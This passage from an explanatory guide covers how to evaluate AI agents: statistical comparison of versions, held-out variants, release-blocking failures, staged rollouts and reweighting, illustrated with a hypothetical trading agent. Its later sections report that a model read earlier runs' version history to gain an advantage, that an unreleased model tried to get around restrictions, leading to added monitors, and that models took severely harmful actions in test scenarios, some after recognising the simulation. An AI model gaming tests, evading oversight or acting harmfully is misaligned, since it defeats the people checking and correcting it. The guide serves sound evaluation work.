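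Averages can hide scenarios that got worse. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) also counts how many tasks change between passing every run and failing at least one. If eight trading scenarios start passing every run and one stops doing so, the exact McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.04. That is reasonable evidence of an overall improvement, but someone should still read the traces from the scenario that got worse.

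#### Held-out variants

Developers who repeatedly adjust a prompt until it passes the same 20 scenarios may end up with a prompt that works only for those scenarios, for example by adding a line for each of the five wordings. Held-out variants, which the people making the repair don't see, can reveal this. A score of 98 percent on the visible variants and 75 percent on the held-out ones would suggest that the repair works better on the visible variants than on the problem in general, provided the old version scored about the same on both sets.

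The held-out set should contain wordings that don't appear in the visible set. If both sets contain "turn $1,000 of my Acme into cash" and only the share price differs, the held-out version tests little that the visible one doesn't. Once developers have read the held-out failures and changed the agent in response, those scenarios belong in the visible set, and the team needs new held-out scenarios.

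The agent must not be able to see earlier test results. Anthropic found that Claude sometimes gained an advantage by reading the version history left by previous runs. Each run should start from a clean copy of the environment.

#### Failures that block a release

If the new version sells 1,000 shares for a customer who wanted to sell five, the team should stop the release until someone has found out why, even if the average score is good. The team doesn't need statistical significance, because one such run shows that the failure can still happen, unless a fault in the simulation caused it.

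The number of runs determines how strict this rule is. A version that makes a severe mistake once in 1,000 runs has a 10 percent chance of being caught in 100 runs and a 55 percent chance in 800. Developers should therefore set the number of runs in advance and shouldn't rerun a failed test until it passes. Requiring a perfect score is usually a mistake when the failures are minor, because a version that succeeds 99 percent of the time would complete 100 independent runs without a failure only 37 percent of the time.

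#### A limited live trial

A version that meets the criteria can go to a small share of customers before everyone gets it. This trial may be too small to reveal a rare failure. If 5 requests in 10,000 end in a bad trade, a trial with 500 requests has only a 22 percent chance of including one, and a 95 percent chance takes about 6,000 requests. During the trial, a person should approve unusually large orders, and the developers should be able to return to the old version immediately. Code can compare each order with the customer's request, so the team can find bad trades without waiting for complaints.

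#### Retiring old scenarios

Scenarios go out of date when the service changes. If the broker added a field for a sum of money, an agent that copied 1,000 into it would be correct, but a rule that expected five shares would fail that agent. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) keeps applying old software tests except where a later change deliberately redefined the behavior. The trading team could use the same standard for removing scenarios and record its reason for each removal.

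A scenario that every recent version passes may still be useful, because the failure could return. The team can run it less often and focus on harder ones. Developers should be suspicious of a scenario that every version fails, since Anthropic says a success rate of zero over many runs usually means the test is broken. AWS recommends a named owner for each category of failure and a review every quarter. After any change to the family, developers should compare two versions only on scenarios that both have run.

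### From a family's failure rate to a production rate

A family's failure rate depends on the mix of scenarios the developers chose, but they can correct for this by reweighting the results if production records show how common each kind of request is. In this hypothetical example, the family contains equal numbers of scenarios for each of three wordings.

| Wording | Failure rate in the family | Share of real requests that name a sum |
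|---|---|---|
| "Sell about [sum] of Acme" | 40% | 10% |
| "I need [sum], so please sell enough Acme" | 10% | 30% |
| "Turn [sum] of my Acme into cash" | 4% | 60% |

The family's average failure rate is 18 percent. Weighted by the real shares, it is 0.1 × 40 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.6 × 4 = 9.4 percent. If 1 percent of all requests name a sum of money, about 9 requests in 10,000 will end in a wrong order.

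Reweighting can't correct for a simulated customer who is too helpful, a broker that accepts invalid orders, or a kind of request that the family leaves out, such as one in another language. The most common group should get the most runs, because here an error of 2 percentage points in the third row would change the result by 1.2 points, compared with 0.2 for the same error in the first row.

Reweighting doesn't work for a set that contains only recorded failures. In the example with 10,000 prompts, the 149 saved prompts contain no information about the 9,851 that passed, and no choice of weights can supply it.

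### Incident-based tests at OpenAI and Anthropic

Two AI companies described this practice in 2026. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* is about an unreleased model that could work on its own for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model behaved in unwanted ways that OpenAI's existing tests had missed, including trying to get around restrictions. OpenAI paused access, built what it calls "incident-derived evaluations", trained the model further and added a monitor that reviews the whole run.

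OpenAI then recreated a few of the situations in which the model had misbehaved and ran the model in them again with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks.

OpenAI also says that improving results on the incident-derived tests led to safer behavior in real use, the most important claim for this method. But it gives no figures and made several changes at once, so readers can't tell how much the tests contributed. It notes that the reruns didn't always repeat the original behavior, because of randomness and imperfect reconstruction. So when an unwanted action doesn't appear in a rerun, the safeguards may not be the reason.

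Anthropic's assessment of its security incidents describes three scenarios that the company built from those incidents and from similar ones at other organizations. The company made them a standard part of its testing before a release. In one scenario, with 150 runs, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1. The improvement over Mythos 5 is far too large to be due to chance, but the difference between the two newer models could easily be.

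In another scenario, none of the company's production models carried out the attack, but a model that Anthropic had deliberately trained in a way that encourages cheating did so in 38 percent of runs. This shows that the test can produce the failure and detect at least one model with the problem, so the production models' zero wasn't simply the result of a test that no model could fail. The trading team can run its old agent to check its own tests in the same way.

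Anthropic warns against treating these percentages as rates in real use, because the model that ran the scenarios was trying to provoke bad behavior and the company doesn't know how often the same conditions arise in practice. The newer models also took severely harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic acknowledges that it had not anticipated the incidents in its earlier tests and that other gaps probably remain.
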